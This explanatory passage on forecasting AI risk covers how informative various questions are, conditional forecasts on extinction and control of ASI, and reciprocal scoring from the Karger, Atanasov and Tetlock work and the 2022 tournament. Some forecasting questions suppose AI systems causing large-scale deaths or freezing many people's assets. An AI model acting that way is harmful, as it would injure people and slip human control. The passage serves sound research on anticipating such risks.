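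The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. It scored 6.34% of the maximum possible value, compared with 0.28% for the best of the popular questions. Another question was whether, by 2030, AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year. Even the best question would leave most of the uncertainty unresolved. The scores come from only eight people, who quickly judged how they would react to events that haven't happened. The researchers plan to check whether forecasters do change their minds as the answers come in.

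One set of questions won't suit everyone. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, people worried about AI mostly wanted to know how alignment research would go, while sceptics wanted to know whether lethal technologies or demonstrations of harmful AI would appear. A few calm years might therefore reassure one group without changing the other's view much.

The sites could publish conditional forecasts more often. Metaculus has a series that pairs the extinction question with four nearer-term questions, so forecasters can say how each answer would change their estimate. The sites could also do this for who builds ASI and who controls it, but the published questions mostly treat the two separately. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests borrowing another person's breakdown of a problem and filling in one's own probabilities. Two people who did this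 with the tree would find out whether they disagree about China, takeoff or alignment.

Forecasters can also get feedback before the outcome is known. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends "reciprocal scoring", in which skilled forecasters join separate teams and each team predicts the other's median answer. Teams get their scores within days, even on questions about human extinction, which couldn't be scored after the event. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the 2022 tournament used this method and also rewarded persuasive arguments and correct predictions of intermediate steps, such as a small pandemic.

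However, a team can score well by sharing the other team's mistakes. Karger and colleagues accept this and treat the scores as an imperfect substitute for real outcomes, to be trusted only where they have helped predict outcomes that can be checked. In the 2022 tournament, both groups were much too cautious about the Mathematical Olympiad, so they could have predicted each other well without learning that they were wrong.
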